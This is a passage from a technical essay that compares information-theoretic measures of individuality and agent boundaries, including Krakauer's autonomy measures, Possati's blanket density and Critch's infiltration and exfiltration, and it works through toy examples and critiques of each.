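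Krakauer and colleagues associate high A* with organisms because evolution and learning have given organisms a lot of information about their surroundings. Many microbes share less information with their surroundings and rely more on continual interaction, so A suits them better. A high nC describes something like a vortex that temperature differences create in a fluid. Researchers still disagree about how to calculate the four finer parts, but this doesn't affect A*, A or nC.

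The interpretation of these numbers has changed, although the formulas have stayed the same. In the 2014 version of *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues took a high nC as a sign that the observer had picked the wrong unit and was looking at a collection of poorly integrated parts. By 2020 they took it as the mark of a third kind of individual. Both readings are reasonable for different cases, but an observer can't tell from the value of nC which case they have.

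The 2020 paper also simulates a system and an environment, each with two possible states. The system's next state depends to adjustable degrees on its own state, the environment's state and the combination of the two. When the environment was random and strongly influenced the system, nC was high. When the environment tended to stay in the same state, A* was high and nC was low, even though the rule governing the system hadn't changed. In a slowly changing environment, the system's present state already reflects how the environment will affect it next, so A* includes the environment's influence. A* therefore measures a relationship between a system and its surroundings, and the same organism could score differently in a stable habitat and an erratic one.

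### Closed systems that still depend on their surroundings

When nC is zero, the system is informationally closed, an idea Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced in 2006. Loosely, as *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) puts it, a closed system can be described without referring to its environment.

A system that has nothing to do with its environment is closed in a trivial way. Chang, Biehl and colleagues (2019), in *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, are more interested in systems that are closed even though their states carry information about the environment. The measure for this is non-trivial informational closure:

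NTIC = A* − A = I(E;S′) − I(E;S′|S)

A system can be closed and still depend on another. Suppose the clocks on a station's platforms are wired to a master clock in the office and copy it every minute. Anyone who can read a platform clock can predict what it will show next, and looking at the master clock wouldn't improve the prediction. The platform clock is therefore closed, although it would stop if somebody cut the wire. An accurate wristwatch, which runs without a master clock, gets exactly the same scores.

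Chang and colleagues describe both routes to closure, which they credit to Bertschinger's group. A system can model its environment, as the watch does in a very simple way, or passively copy a predictable input, as the platform clock does. They expect copying to work badly for most real organisms, whose senses give them a partial and noisy view. The platform clock is therefore an unusual case, but it still shows that closure is not good evidence that a boundary keeps influence out.

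The distinction between being closed and being independent may still matter in living things. *Community First Theory* examines communities of genetically identical *Tetrahymena*, a swimming single-celled organism. Some communities divided into coupled cells and informationally closed cells, while others divided into coupled cells and independent cells. The two kinds of community differed in how faithfully the cells passed on their ways of moving to later generations. This suggests that the measures detect a real difference between communities, but the analysis assumes each cell is a unit, so it can't show that the cell is the right unit.

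Bertschinger and colleagues also had trouble dividing credit between a system and its environment. In *Autonomy* (2008), they recommend the measure A, which is conditioned on the environment's history, when the system can't influence its environment and the two don't act in combination. When the system fully controls its environment, they recommend A* instead. If the two influence each other, as agents and their environments usually do, the correlations alone don't show which is responsible. A causal version of the measure can resolve this if the observer knows how the parts interact, but not when an effect requires the system and environment together. The researchers also came to doubt the "seemingly innocent system-environment distinction" they had started with.

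A summary of a system can also be closed relative to the details it leaves out, meaning that those details wouldn't help anyone predict the summary's next value. For example, the gaps between one nerve cell's signals are irregular, but the number of signals over a longer period is much steadier. Chang and colleagues argue that brains can therefore be closed at a coarse scale and not at a fine one. However, a simple example shows that some closed summaries aren't individuals, so closure alone doesn't determine the right scale independently of an observer.

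### Two bits that copy each other

Suppose a system X and its environment Y are each a single bit. Their starting values are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. At every step, each bit independently keeps its own value with probability 1 − c or copies the other's with probability c.

The uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

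Someone who knows only X should predict that X will stay the same. This is wrong only if X copies Y and Y happens to be different, which has probability c/2, so the uncertainty is h(c/2). For someone who knows both bits there is no uncertainty if they agree, and h(c) if they differ, which averages h(c)/2. The difference is the information that Y adds:

nC = h(c/2) − h(c)/2

Someone who knows only Y should predict that X will end up equal to Y. This is wrong if the bits differ and X keeps its value, which has probability (1 − c)/2. The information that X adds is therefore

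A = h((1 − c)/2) − h(c)/2

| Chance of copying, c | A*: X alone | nC: what Y adds | A: what X adds, given Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At c = 0 the bits are plainly two systems. As c rises, X depends more and more on Y, but the numbers change smoothly, and there is no value of c at which the two systems become one. As with the grip on Bohr's stick, a yes or no answer requires a threshold or a comparison.

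The most natural comparison is between what each bit adds to the other, which makes c = 0.5 the dividing line. It isn't the only one. Comparing nC with A* puts the line at about 0.42, because A* leaves out what the bits can predict only together. Someone might also want to count influence in both directions, as Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary does with inward and outward leakage. (Here the two directions are equal, since the bits follow the same rule.)

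At c = 1 the bits swap values at every step, so X's next state comes entirely from Y. Even this coupling, the strongest in the table, depends on the choice of variables. An observer who follows each value as it moves between X and Y, instead of watching one location, finds two values that never change and never affect each other.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, asks how wide a range of thresholds gives the same answer, which avoids having to pick a single one. The paper studies grids of cells that all follow one fixed rule, such as a rule that a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its neighbours are 1. Doubrovinski proves that under this rule a pattern q cells wide splits into four individuals by step q, and that the split holds over a range of thresholds that grows roughly as q². For a large pattern, almost any sensible threshold gives four individuals.

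This is an improvement where there is such a range, but it helps less with the two bits. At c = 0.1, any threshold for nC above 0.05 bits keeps them separate, and at c = 0.5, any threshold above 0.31 bits does. The range shows that the bits are more separate at c = 0.1, which was already clear from nC, but it doesn't determine the coupling at which they become one.

### Larger systems score better

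If X and Y are the whole world, the pair is closed at every value of c, because nothing outside it can add information. At c = 0, each bit is also closed by itself. Closure alone therefore can't distinguish one tightly coupled system from two unrelated ones.

Making a system larger doesn't always make it more closed. Adding a variable removes that variable's influence from nC, but can add the influence of whatever affects it from outside the enlarged system. For example, if the weather is added to a description of a bear, the weather no longer counts as an outside influence, but the sun and the oceans now do. Only a system that includes everything is certain to be closed, so searching for closure alone tends to lead to units that are too large.

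A* and A have a worse version of this problem, because they never fall when a system grows. In 2014, Krakauer and colleagues suggested enlarging the system until doing so no longer improved predictions. They argued that adding an organism's metabolism to a description of its movements should help to predict the organism, whereas adding a second individual's limbs shouldn't. But the second individual's limbs then become part of the system being predicted, and their present position predicts their next position very well, so A* goes up even if the two individuals have never met.

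The 2020 paper acknowledges this. Krakauer and colleagues write that the measures are not enough to find precise boundaries, and that one would have to add a cost for size. They leave the choice of cost open, and the two bits show how much depends on it:

| Chance of copying, c | A* of X alone | A* of the pair | Gain from adding Y | Pair minus the sum of its bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
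| 0.1 | 0.71 | 1.51 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

(The figures are in bits, and each is rounded separately.)

The simplest penalty is a fixed number of bits for each variable. With a penalty of 0.7 bits, adding Y to X is worthwhile when the two bits are unrelated, because it gains a whole bit, but not at c = 0.5, when it gains only 0.62 bits. The penalty should instead favor adding Y when it is related to X. A fixed penalty favors predictable variables, whether or not they are related to the rest of the system.

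Comparing the pair with the sum of its parts works better. The amount by which the pair exceeds that sum is zero for unrelated bits and grows with the coupling. Integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness, is a more elaborate comparison of a whole with its parts. The same choice of what to compare arises in algorithms that decide whether to merge coupled agents. But even an excess of 0.08 bits is more than zero, so on a strict reading any coupling makes one system. A more lenient reading again needs a threshold.

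*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* adapts the approach to simulated ecosystems and defines individuals more strictly. A group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and if adding anything to it makes the prediction worse. Additions can't lower plain A*, so no group can meet the second requirement unless the score is adjusted for size, and which groups count as individuals depends on that adjustment. A group's environment is the total population of all the other species. The model leaves out rainfall and temperature, which is harmless in a simulation without weather, but in a real forest two species that respond to the same rain could look like parts of one individual.

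Even with the right score, finding the best division requires a large search. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* gives the number of ways to divide n variables into a system and an environment as 2ⁿ − 2, which is two for the pair of bits but over a million for 20 variables. In practice, researchers have to choose which divisions to test, so they won't find a boundary they didn't think to try.

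Searching over summaries as well as sets of variables makes the problem harder. In the two-bit world, one such summary is whether X and Y agree. If they agree now, they will agree at the next step, and if they differ, they will agree at the next step with probability 2c(1 − c), whichever of them is 1. Knowing the values of X and Y does not improve this prediction, so the summary is closed at every c, while X is closed only at c = 0. Nobody would call whether X and Y agree an individual. It corresponds to the difference between the two room temperatures, which also passed the statistical tests for being a system of its own.

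### Once the bits agree

All these numbers are for bits whose present values are independent. If c is strictly between 0 and 1, the values don't stay independent. Bits that differ come to agree after an average of 5.6 steps at c = 0.1, or 2 steps at c = 0.5, and then never differ again, because copying an identical value changes nothing.

If an observer starts recording after that point, both bits are constant within a single run, so every measure is zero. Across many runs, both bits are 0 in half the runs and 1 in the other half. X then predicts its own next state perfectly, so A* is 1 bit. Y adds nothing to that prediction once X is known, so nC is 0, and X adds nothing once Y is known, so A is also 0. NTIC is at its maximum of 1 bit. In the observer's data, X looks like a closed system that carries perfect information about its environment, whether c is 0.1 or 0.9.

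The coupling is still there, so if someone flips Y, X copies the new value with probability c. An experimenter who repeatedly sets both bits at random and observes the next step will recover the original values of nC, 0.05 bits at c = 0.1 and 0.31 bits at c = 0.5. Similarly, the pushing of the two people leaning on opposite sides of a door became visible only when one of them stepped back.

A longer record wouldn't help, because two uncoupled bits that started out equal would produce the same data as two coupled bits that have come to agree. The uncoupled bits are still two systems by any standard. Doubrovinski proves a similar result for grids of cells, where two worlds can have identical histories and still contain different individuals. Since an exact copy of an object has the same contents as the original, Doubrovinski counts the two as separate if changing one has no effect on the other.

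Some measures of unity give the opposite answer for the same record. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, defines an entity as a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable. When the bits start out independent, seeing a 1 at X doesn't change the probability of a 1 at Y. Once they agree, it raises that probability from one half to one. So the pair of values at a single moment becomes an entity just as nC falls to zero. Uncoupled bits that started out equal would also count as an entity, because the probabilities don't show why the bits agree. Biehl's approach has an advantage for agents that move, because an entity is a particular pattern in space and time rather than a fixed set of variables. A soap bubble also qualifies as an entity, but Biehl requires an agent to act, perceive and pursue goals as well.

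The choice between watching and intervening also changes the results for more complicated agents. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared measures on 97 simulated agents that had evolved to follow a path, each controlled by a small network. The symbols for left and right turns were fixed in one version of the task, but in two harder versions their meaning changed from trial to trial, so an agent did best by working out the current meaning and remembering it.

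Albantakis first calculated A from the agents' ordinary behavior, using their sensors to represent the environment. It was close to zero in the easy task and about 1 bit in the harder ones, roughly the amount needed to remember which symbol means left. But it hardly varied among agents doing the same task, even though their networks were very different. Albantakis also calculated a version of A by setting the sensors to every possible state, and this version did vary among those agents. The two versions had a correlation of 0.70, so they are related but not interchangeable. The version based on behavior seems mostly to measure what the task requires, while the version based on intervention gives more information about how each agent works.

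Intervening also requires a distribution, because someone has to choose how often to set Y to each value. If they nearly always set it to 1, Y varies little, so X can carry little information about it and nC is small again. Albantakis gave every state the same probability, while Bertschinger and colleagues' causal measure weights states by how often they normally occur. The mechanism is the same either way, but equal probabilities suit questions about what it can do, and normal frequencies suit those about what it usually does.

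### Blanket density

The measures so far grade a system by how well it predicts itself. Possati (2025), in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization*, grades the boundary instead. Possati proposes that every point in space has a blanket density, which says how well the region around the point separates what is inside it from what is outside:

ρ = 1 − I(inside; outside | blanket) / I(inside; outside)

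The density ρ ranges from 0, when the blanket accounts for none of the dependence between inside and outside, to 1, when it accounts for all of it. Possati states this density "relative to an observer and their scale of observation". To calculate it, the observer chooses two distances from the point. Everything within the smaller distance counts as inside, everything beyond the larger one counts as outside, and the ring between them is the blanket. Possati's simulations use 0.1 and 0.2. With those distances, a membrane 0.15 from the point would fall in the blanket, while one at 0.3 would be part of the outside. An observer who chose different distances could therefore get a different density for the same cell.

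The density is a ratio, and that makes it misleading when inside and outside are nearly independent. For the two rooms with the working heater as the blanket, the formula gives

| Strength of heater, c | Information left after conditioning on the heater | Blanket density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | under 0.000005 bits | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.03 bits | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.74 bits | 0.35 |

At c = 0.1 the heater is almost a perfect blanket, but its density is only 0.75. The density stays near 0.75 however weak the heater gets, because the dependence available to remove shrinks along with the dependence that remains. Two people can therefore disagree about how good the same boundary is if one judges it by the amount of leakage and the other by the proportion.

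The ratio can also go outside the range from 0 to 1. Conditioning on the lamp in the earlier example makes two independent coins dependent, so the formula divides one bit by zero. Possati handles such cases by adding a tiny constant to the denominator and raising any result below 0.001 to that value. The lamp then gets almost the same density as a blanket that does nothing, even though conditioning on the lamp makes the coins dependent.

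Possati uses the density, ρ, in a theory of how agents move. Simulated agents move toward lower free energy, slowing where the density is high and stopping where it is 1. Possati builds in this slowing by multiplying each agent's speed by 1 − ρ, so it is not evidence that real boundaries hold agents back. Possati takes no position on whether the density is a real property of physical space, and adds that one point can belong to different systems' blankets depending on the scale and the context.

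## Critch's definition of a boundary and the claim that agents can agree on it

Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, proposes a definition of a boundary that distinguishes an animal that hears a predator and runs from an animal hit by a bullet. Environmental determination, nC, doesn't distinguish them, because it rises whenever the environment helps predict a system's next state, as it does in both cases. Critch wants the definition for AI safety, so that people could ask an AI system to respect human boundaries, and he thinks very different agents could agree on where those boundaries are.

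### Four parts and two kinds of leak

Critch defines a "living system" rather than an "agent", since many living things aren't very agent-like. A living system is (a) a part of the world with (b) a boundary that approximately separates its interior from everything else, in the sense that causal influence between the two has to pass through the boundary. The boundary has (c) active features that carry influence outward and passive features that carry it inward, and (d) the boundary and interior together make decisions that maintain all four properties.

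To define a boundary precisely, Critch splits the complete state of the world at each time step into four variables: the environment (E), the passive boundary (P), the active boundary (A) and the interior (V, for "viscera"). For a bacterium, P might be its receptors, A the tails it swims with, V its internal chemistry, and E the pond and the rest of the universe. Together, the four variables must cover the whole state without overlapping. They don't have to be separate regions of space, and Wentworth's answer about the moving walker also relies on this freedom.

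With V′ for the next state of V, and so on, the two kinds of leak are

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)
Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Agg stands for some way of combining the time steps, such as taking the average or the maximum.

Infiltration is how much the environment helps to predict the next state of the interior and the active boundary, given the present state of the whole system. It differs from nC only in leaving out the next state of the passive boundary. The environment can therefore affect the passive boundary in any way, and the interior can respond a step later, without any infiltration. The sound of a predator affects the interior through the passive boundary in this way, but a bullet affects it directly.

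Exfiltration is the flow of information from the inside to the outside without passing through the boundary. For example, a mind-reader could learn someone's plans without waiting for them to speak or act. *Boundaries vs Frames* (Garrabrant, 2022) describes keeping outside influence out as protecting the inside's free will, and keeping information in as protecting its privacy.

Real boundaries always leak a little. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Lakin, 2023) gives two examples: viruses affect people in ways they can't control, and brain waves spread beyond the skull. Critch therefore calls his boundary an *approximate* directed Markov blanket.

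### Why a leak spoils the decision rule

A decision rule, in Critch's sense, takes the present states of the interior and both parts of the boundary, and gives a probability for each possible next state of the interior and the active boundary. The rule leaves out the environment, so it can describe the system exactly only if infiltration is zero, meaning that the environment makes no further difference to what the system does next.

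Suppose a toxin is in the water half the time, at random, and a bacterium's receptors can't detect it. When the toxin is present, it seeps through the membrane and stops the bacterium from swimming one time in ten. Without the toxin, the bacterium always swims. The best available rule predicts a 5% chance of stopping at every step, which is too low when the toxin is present and too high when it isn't.

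One of the measures of error that Critch suggests is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra surprise, in bits, for someone who predicts with the rule instead of the true probabilities. By a standard identity, this error has two components at each step:

error of a rule = infiltration + divergence of the rule from the best available rule

Neither component can be negative, and only the second depends on the rule. In the toxin example, infiltration is 0.05 bits, so every rule has an error of at least 0.05 bits.

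A small error means that the rule predicts the system well, even if the system decides badly. For example, a rule that describes a moth flying into a candle could be very accurate.

Infiltration can also be zero while something is getting through the membrane. Suppose the bacterium evolves a receptor that always registers the toxin. Anyone who knows the receptor's state then knows whether the toxin is present, so the environment adds nothing to the prediction and infiltration falls to zero. But the toxin still seeps in and stops the bacterium one time in ten. Lakin (2024), in *Agent membranes and causal distance*, takes low infiltration as a sign that nothing is piercing the membrane, which would be a mistake in this case. Detecting this leak would take an intervention, such as blocking the receptor.

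### Keeping the boundary going

Part (d) of the definition is deliberately circular, because the system's decisions have to preserve what makes it a decision-maker. Critch expresses this by combining a rule's errors over a period of time and calling the rule a good fit if the result is small. For a rule to fit well, infiltration must stay low throughout the period, and the system's choices must not ruin the rule's later accuracy. For example, a rule that took a bacterium into boiling water would soon stop describing anything.

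The environment has a matching "situation rule", which predicts P′ and E′ from A, P and E. It is exact only if exfiltration is zero. When this rule continues to fit, the environment is hospitable enough for the system to survive, and Critch suggests that this could define a living thing's niche. The two rules are symmetric, so, as with Beck and Ramstead's equations, the mathematics alone doesn't determine which side is alive.

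Critch's formal condition is also weaker than his verbal one. In words, a living system's decisions *perpetuate* its boundary, but the mathematics only requires that they don't destroy it. A stone could therefore meet the formal condition. Critch counts any function of the right form as a decision rule, and the rule "warm up when the surface is warm, and otherwise stay much the same" could fit a stone for thousands of years. The condition doesn't require the system's own activity to be the reason the rule keeps fitting. Barandiaran and colleagues rule out the stone by requiring a system to produce its own boundary.

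Critch arrived at nearly the same four-part diagram as the one used in active inference, Friston's account of how living things perceive and act. But he rejects the idea that organisms minimize surprise. He thinks many are better described as settling for what is good enough, and that they exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers.

### Crossing a boundary and violating it

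Living things sometimes open their boundaries to one another. Critch gives the example of two paramecia, single-celled organisms he names Alex and Bailey. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up and exchange DNA with Bailey. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and that rule leads Bailey to open up too, the DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. If Alex instead forced the same DNA through the membrane, bypassing Bailey's decision rule, that would violate the boundary.

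In a 2023 post, Lakin drops this distinction and defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a person's Markov blanket. By that definition, a surgeon violates the boundary of a patient who asked for the operation, so Critch's version is closer to what people usually mean by a violation.

Critch's definition has trouble with deception. Many viruses enter a cell by attaching to a receptor that the cell uses for something else. The cell's decision rule is working when the cell takes the virus in, but Critch can still call this a violation because the virus goes on to wreck the rule. A swindler who talks someone out of their savings is a harder case, because the victim's way of making decisions may be undamaged. One commenter on Lakin's post argued that it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can only come in through the expected channels. The commenter added that a sufficiently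 harmful idea might not need to come in at all, since a mind could construct it while trying to understand its surroundings.

The new DNA may change how the paramecium Bailey behaves, so Bailey's old decision rule might have agreed to an exchange that replaces that rule. If a boundary is intact only while a particular rule keeps fitting the agent's behavior, it is unclear whether Bailey's boundary survived, and Critch doesn't address this.

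### A boundary that belongs to both sides

Garrabrant liked Critch's post very much but wanted several parts to be different. One of his objections, which he called a philosophical nitpick, is that the boundary should count as part of both the organism and the environment. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, he defines a thick boundary as the overlap between the two.

Suppose a cell's membrane has 2 possible states, its interior has 3 and its surroundings have 5. Critch counts the membrane once, which gives 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 combinations. Garrabrant includes the membrane in both the cell and the surroundings, so the cell has 6 states and the surroundings have 10. Half of the resulting 60 combinations are impossible because they put the membrane in two different states at once, which leaves the same 30. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to count the membrane, though Garrabrant's version suits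 something like the placenta, which is hard to assign to only one side.

His objection to the active and passive parts matters more. He would define the active part as the smallest part of the boundary that carries all the information from the interior, and the passive part as the smallest that carries all the information from the environment. These parts can overlap, unlike Critch's.

Critch replied that he had only required one side to *primarily* control each feature of the boundary. To decide which side does, he would use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing credit. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could join. For a system and its environment, the system's share is the average of A* and A, two measures that Krakauer and colleagues calculate separately. For example, the method would credit half of the information that a bear's body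 fat shares with the date to the bear and half to the calendar.

Garrabrant accepted that he had been responding to an old draft, but he still doubted that the two parts are natural categories, because some features seem to be controlled by both sides or by neither. For example, if someone in another building controls the heater between the two rooms, neither room controls it. Critch can handle this case because his four variables include everything. The person controlling the heater belongs to the environment, so the heater is part of the first room's passive boundary.

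Both rooms control the switched-off heater and affect it equally, so their Shapley values are tied. If the heater counts as active, the second room's effect on it is infiltration, and if it counts as passive, the first room's effect on it is exfiltration. As with the history blanket, giving each face of the heater its own temperature removes the problem. Critch acknowledged the prior question of how to divide the boundary into features.

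### What observers would have to agree on first

Critch writes that preserving boundaries is a special kind of preference because it has a "(relatively) objective or intersubjectively verifiable meaning". His reason is that the definition uses only mutual information and causation, and doesn't mention what anybody wants. Two observers will therefore calculate the same infiltration, even if one is trying to protect the system and the other is trying to eat it, provided they first agree on the variables and probabilities.

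One choice that affects the result is the length of a time step. Suppose that every second the environment is in one of two states at random, that a receptor copies the environment one second later, and that the interior copies the receptor one second after that. Someone who records everything once a second will find no infiltration, but someone who records every two seconds will find one bit, the most possible here, because the environment's influence passes through the receptor into the interior between records. Critch mentions that the step length could be made adjustable but doesn't think this is crucial. In this example, it determines whether the system has a perfect boundary or none. A realist can answer that the faster record is better because it shows the route the influence took. That seems right, and it gives observers a good reason to choose short steps if their instruments allow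 it.

They also need to combine the steps in the same way. If one bit gets through at one step in a thousand and nothing gets through at the others, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. An observer who cares about gradual erosion might use the average, while one who worries about a single fatal breach would use the maximum.

Infiltration also depends on the probabilities of events outside the membrane. Take a toxin that the receptors can't detect and that always stops the bacterium from swimming. If it is present half the time, infiltration is 1 bit. If it is present one time in a hundred, infiltration is 0.08 bits, and if it is never present, infiltration is zero. The membrane is equally permeable in all three cases. The formal definition has one correct set of probabilities, which comes from the world's starting conditions and laws. But no observer knows these,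 and no observer could record V, A, P and E, because together they describe everything. Critch leaves simplified versions of the variables for later work. In practice, two agents would have to choose simplified variables and compare estimates based on them.

The most difficult choice is how to split up the world. Garrabrant distinguishes between dividing the world's *objects* and dividing its *states*. Two light switches are two objects with four possible joint states. One way to specify the joint state is to say whether each switch is on. Another is to say whether the left switch is on and whether the two switches match. There are three ways to factor the four states into a pair of yes-or-no questions, and only one of them treats the switches as two separate things.

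Garrabrant argues that starting with a ready-made list of objects means starting with half of the problem solved, and that the list could be wrong. He adds that this argument is weaker than it sounds, because listing the basic objects is a different kind of step from drawing boundaries around them. There may be no such list for genes, ideas and algorithms. Garrabrant's earlier work looked for one true underlying way of factoring the world, and he now thinks that "things won't be that simple".

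Critch replied that he also wants his boundaries to cover more than physical objects, since a social boundary isn't easy to express in terms of particles. The two then mostly agreed and discussed terminology.

However, this freedom allows some very strange boundaries. If a boundary can be empty, even the difference between the two room temperatures meets every formal condition for being a living system, because it isn't coupled to anything when the heater is off. Requiring boundaries to be non-empty would exclude this example, but it wouldn't determine which of the remaining ways to split the world is right.

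A commenter on Garrabrant's post thought a definition could allow two different but equally valid boundaries in the same world. This view is reasonable and fits Garrabrant's conclusion, but it makes agreement harder, because two agents must pick the same boundary before they can check whether it is intact.

### From a shared measure to a shared norm

Critch also claims that groups of living systems will tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries. He labels this "speculation" and adds that he thinks there is a theorem to be found. The earlier claims were part of his definition or followed from it, but this one is a prediction that the post doesn't prove.

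The argument relies on a Schelling point, an option that people settle on without discussion because it stands out. For example, two friends who get separated in a city might both go to the main station. Critch thinks respect for boundaries stands out in a similar way. Most preferences are specific to whoever has them, but any sufficiently capable agent could understand a preference stated in terms of information and causes. Very different agents could therefore recognize and agree to it.

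Critch's real-world example is the Belmont Report, which sets out ethical principles for research on human subjects in the United States and requires scientists to respect their subjects' autonomy. He describes science as a kind of superhuman intelligence that has learned to treat individual humans with respect. But people wrote the Belmont Report to protect other people, so it shows that humans value autonomy, which is weak evidence about what unrelated kinds of agents would agree on.

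In a later essay, *Acausal normalcy*, Critch suggests that what is common creates a Schelling point for what everyone agrees is desirable. If so, the fact that nearly all living things maintain boundaries would help make respect for boundaries a norm. But breaking other organisms' boundaries is also extremely common, since predators and parasites live by doing it. Critch can reply that his claim is only about interactions that benefit both sides, and a lion has nothing to negotiate with a zebra. This reply makes his claim more plausible but narrower.

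There is a better argument that such a norm would benefit those who follow it. *What is autonomy?* (2024), also by Lakin, points out that an agent can protect itself from a threat by keeping far away or having a good boundary. Agents that can rely on their boundaries don't need the distance, so they can work closely together. This gives them a reason to want the norm, but wanting it isn't enough to establish it.

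*Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* tries to show how a norm of respecting boundaries might become established. In one example, from Dennett, a person is selling a used computer that might normally bring $550. A buyer who notices that the seller is already happy with the price can push it lower. In another, a poker player pretends to match a bet without putting in the full amount, to find out how the others will react. If the table tolerates this, honest players leave for a table that doesn't. The post compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of that game, each of the two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't, so the norm should spread.

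This is a plausible account of how honest dealing can spread, provided people are free to leave. But neither example involves a leak in Critch's sense. The buyer reads the seller's face, which is part of the seller's active boundary, and the poker player fools the others through their eyes, which are part of their passive boundaries, so infiltration and exfiltration could both be zero. The examples therefore support a norm against taking advantage of people rather than a norm about boundaries.

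*Agent Foundations Reminds Me of Continental Philosophy* (2026) makes two more general complaints. Its author likes the concept of a boundary but worries that Critch's mathematics gives unjustified precision to something inherently approximate, and also thinks that labels like "speculation" can work as permission to say anything. The complaint about labels seems unfair to Critch, whose label clearly separates the definition from the prediction. The worry about precision has more force because, although Critch allows for approximation by measuring leaks in bits instead of requiring them to be zero, nobody can measure the variables in his formulas.

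### Children, closets and rocks

One commenter on Critch's post thought it was a mistake to start with boundaries and treat opening them as an exception. The commenter compared this to people who find cars so useful for getting to places that they never get out of them. It would be better, on this view, to ask which boundaries work well given the situation and the goal. The commenter offered three cases:

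- A baby starts with no boundaries before conception and acquires them gradually. Are they complete at 10, 15 or 20?
- A dying person may lose agency over several years. How should a theory describe boundaries that fade away?
- Two people are locked in a tiny closet, where neither can have any personal space. They still need some way to get along.

Critch's definition allows for gradual change, because infiltration and exfiltration are matters of degree. But they may not change when the commenter expects. A newborn takes in milk by mouth and sounds by ear, so its causal boundary could be nearly as good as an adult's. But it lacks the standing to make its own decisions, which depends on how other people treat it. Similarly, in the closet case, each person's skin is still intact, but they have lost a space that others normally agree to leave alone. Another commenter liked the first two cases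 but made much the same point about the third, replying that boundaries in Critch's sense aren't things that people "set" or "establish".

Lakin prefers the word "membrane" partly for this reason. He describes a membrane as something that maintains itself when the environment disturbs it and gives an agent some control over what enters and leaves. A bacterium does this with channels in its cell membrane, and a secure computer system does it by checking what it receives and signing what it sends. Both gain what he calls causal distance, which protects them as if they were a thousand miles from anyone with a gun. Membranes in this sense don't depend on anyone's preferences. When a commenter on his 2023 post called the boundary between agent and environment a subjective line in the sand, Lakin answered that he didn't think it was straightforwardly subjective.

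He has also given a reason why people can't put their boundaries wherever they like. If they could, he might draw his own boundary around you and shoot anyone he disliked who tried to talk to you. But you would probably fight back. Such resistance also gives him a test for other agents, because he can control rocks without difficulty but runs into trouble when he tries to control people. On this view, the pressure that agents put on one another limits what each of them can claim.

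Resistance is an unreliable test for agents. Nobody can control a hurricane, and an anaesthetized patient doesn't resist at all. The result also depends on who is testing, because someone with better tools can control more things. If the test defined agency, a bacterium would stop being an agent once biologists learned to steer it. The test works better as evidence about where the boundary is between two agents already known to be there. If two countries claim the same valley, any observer can check which of them can keep the other out, though that may have no bearing on who ought to have it.

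### One agent in several places

The boundaries so far all separate a system from things that affect it. Critch also discusses functional decision theory, which groups systems together even if they never affect each other. Under this theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of the function it computes in every system that computes that function.

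Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms, with no contact between them. If each copy treats the other's choice as fixed, it will cheat, and both will do badly. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because both copies are running the same function and will therefore do the same thing. In Critch's description, an agent that thinks this way draws its boundary around every part of the world that is running the function and considers all of it to be itself. (Some algorithms that search for agents in data also merge identical ones.)

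Infiltration and exfiltration between the two rooms are zero, so by those measures there are two systems with perfect boundaries. Functional decision theory treats them as one agent for decision-making. The two counts differ even though they rest on the same physical facts, namely that the rooms are unconnected and the programs match.

Critch points out that the theory still requires drawing boundaries. Two algorithms that are identical, or nearly so, have to recognize or decide that they are computing the same function, and that requires some view about what counts as an input, an output or an internal step. The theory moves the problem from physical space into the space of possible algorithms. For example, two pocket calculators that multiply by different methods compute the same function from the keys pressed to the number displayed, but they go through different internal steps. They count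 as running the same thing only if the description leaves those steps out.

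## Tests that intervene on a system to find its agents

Two copies of a program that play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms always make the same choice. So would two programs joined by a cable, if the second copied the first. Someone who saw only a record of the choices couldn't tell these cases apart. But if an experimenter changes the first program's choice and the second's changes too, something must connect them.

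### What an experimenter can learn by changing things

*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) turns this idea into a measurement. The researchers simulate rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. They use a fair coin to decide whether to switch one cell's value, then calculate the mutual information between the coin toss and a later state of another cell. Two cells can share information without affecting each other if a third cell affects both. But nothing in the simulation affects the coin, so any information the second cell shares with it must come from switching the first cell.

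They also run a version in which they keep resetting everything outside the candidate agent to the values it would have had without the flip. If the effect inside the agent still lasts, the agent's own parts kept it going. If the effect disappears, it depended on feedback through the surroundings.

Random intervention can still miss an influence. Suppose a lamp lights only when two coins match, and an experimenter sets one coin at random while the other is a fair coin that nobody can see. The lamp is lit half the time whether the first coin shows heads or tails, so the experimenter measures zero bits of influence. Yet turning the first coin over would always have changed whether the lamp was lit. The influence an experimenter can detect by intervening therefore depends partly on what else they can see or hold fixed.

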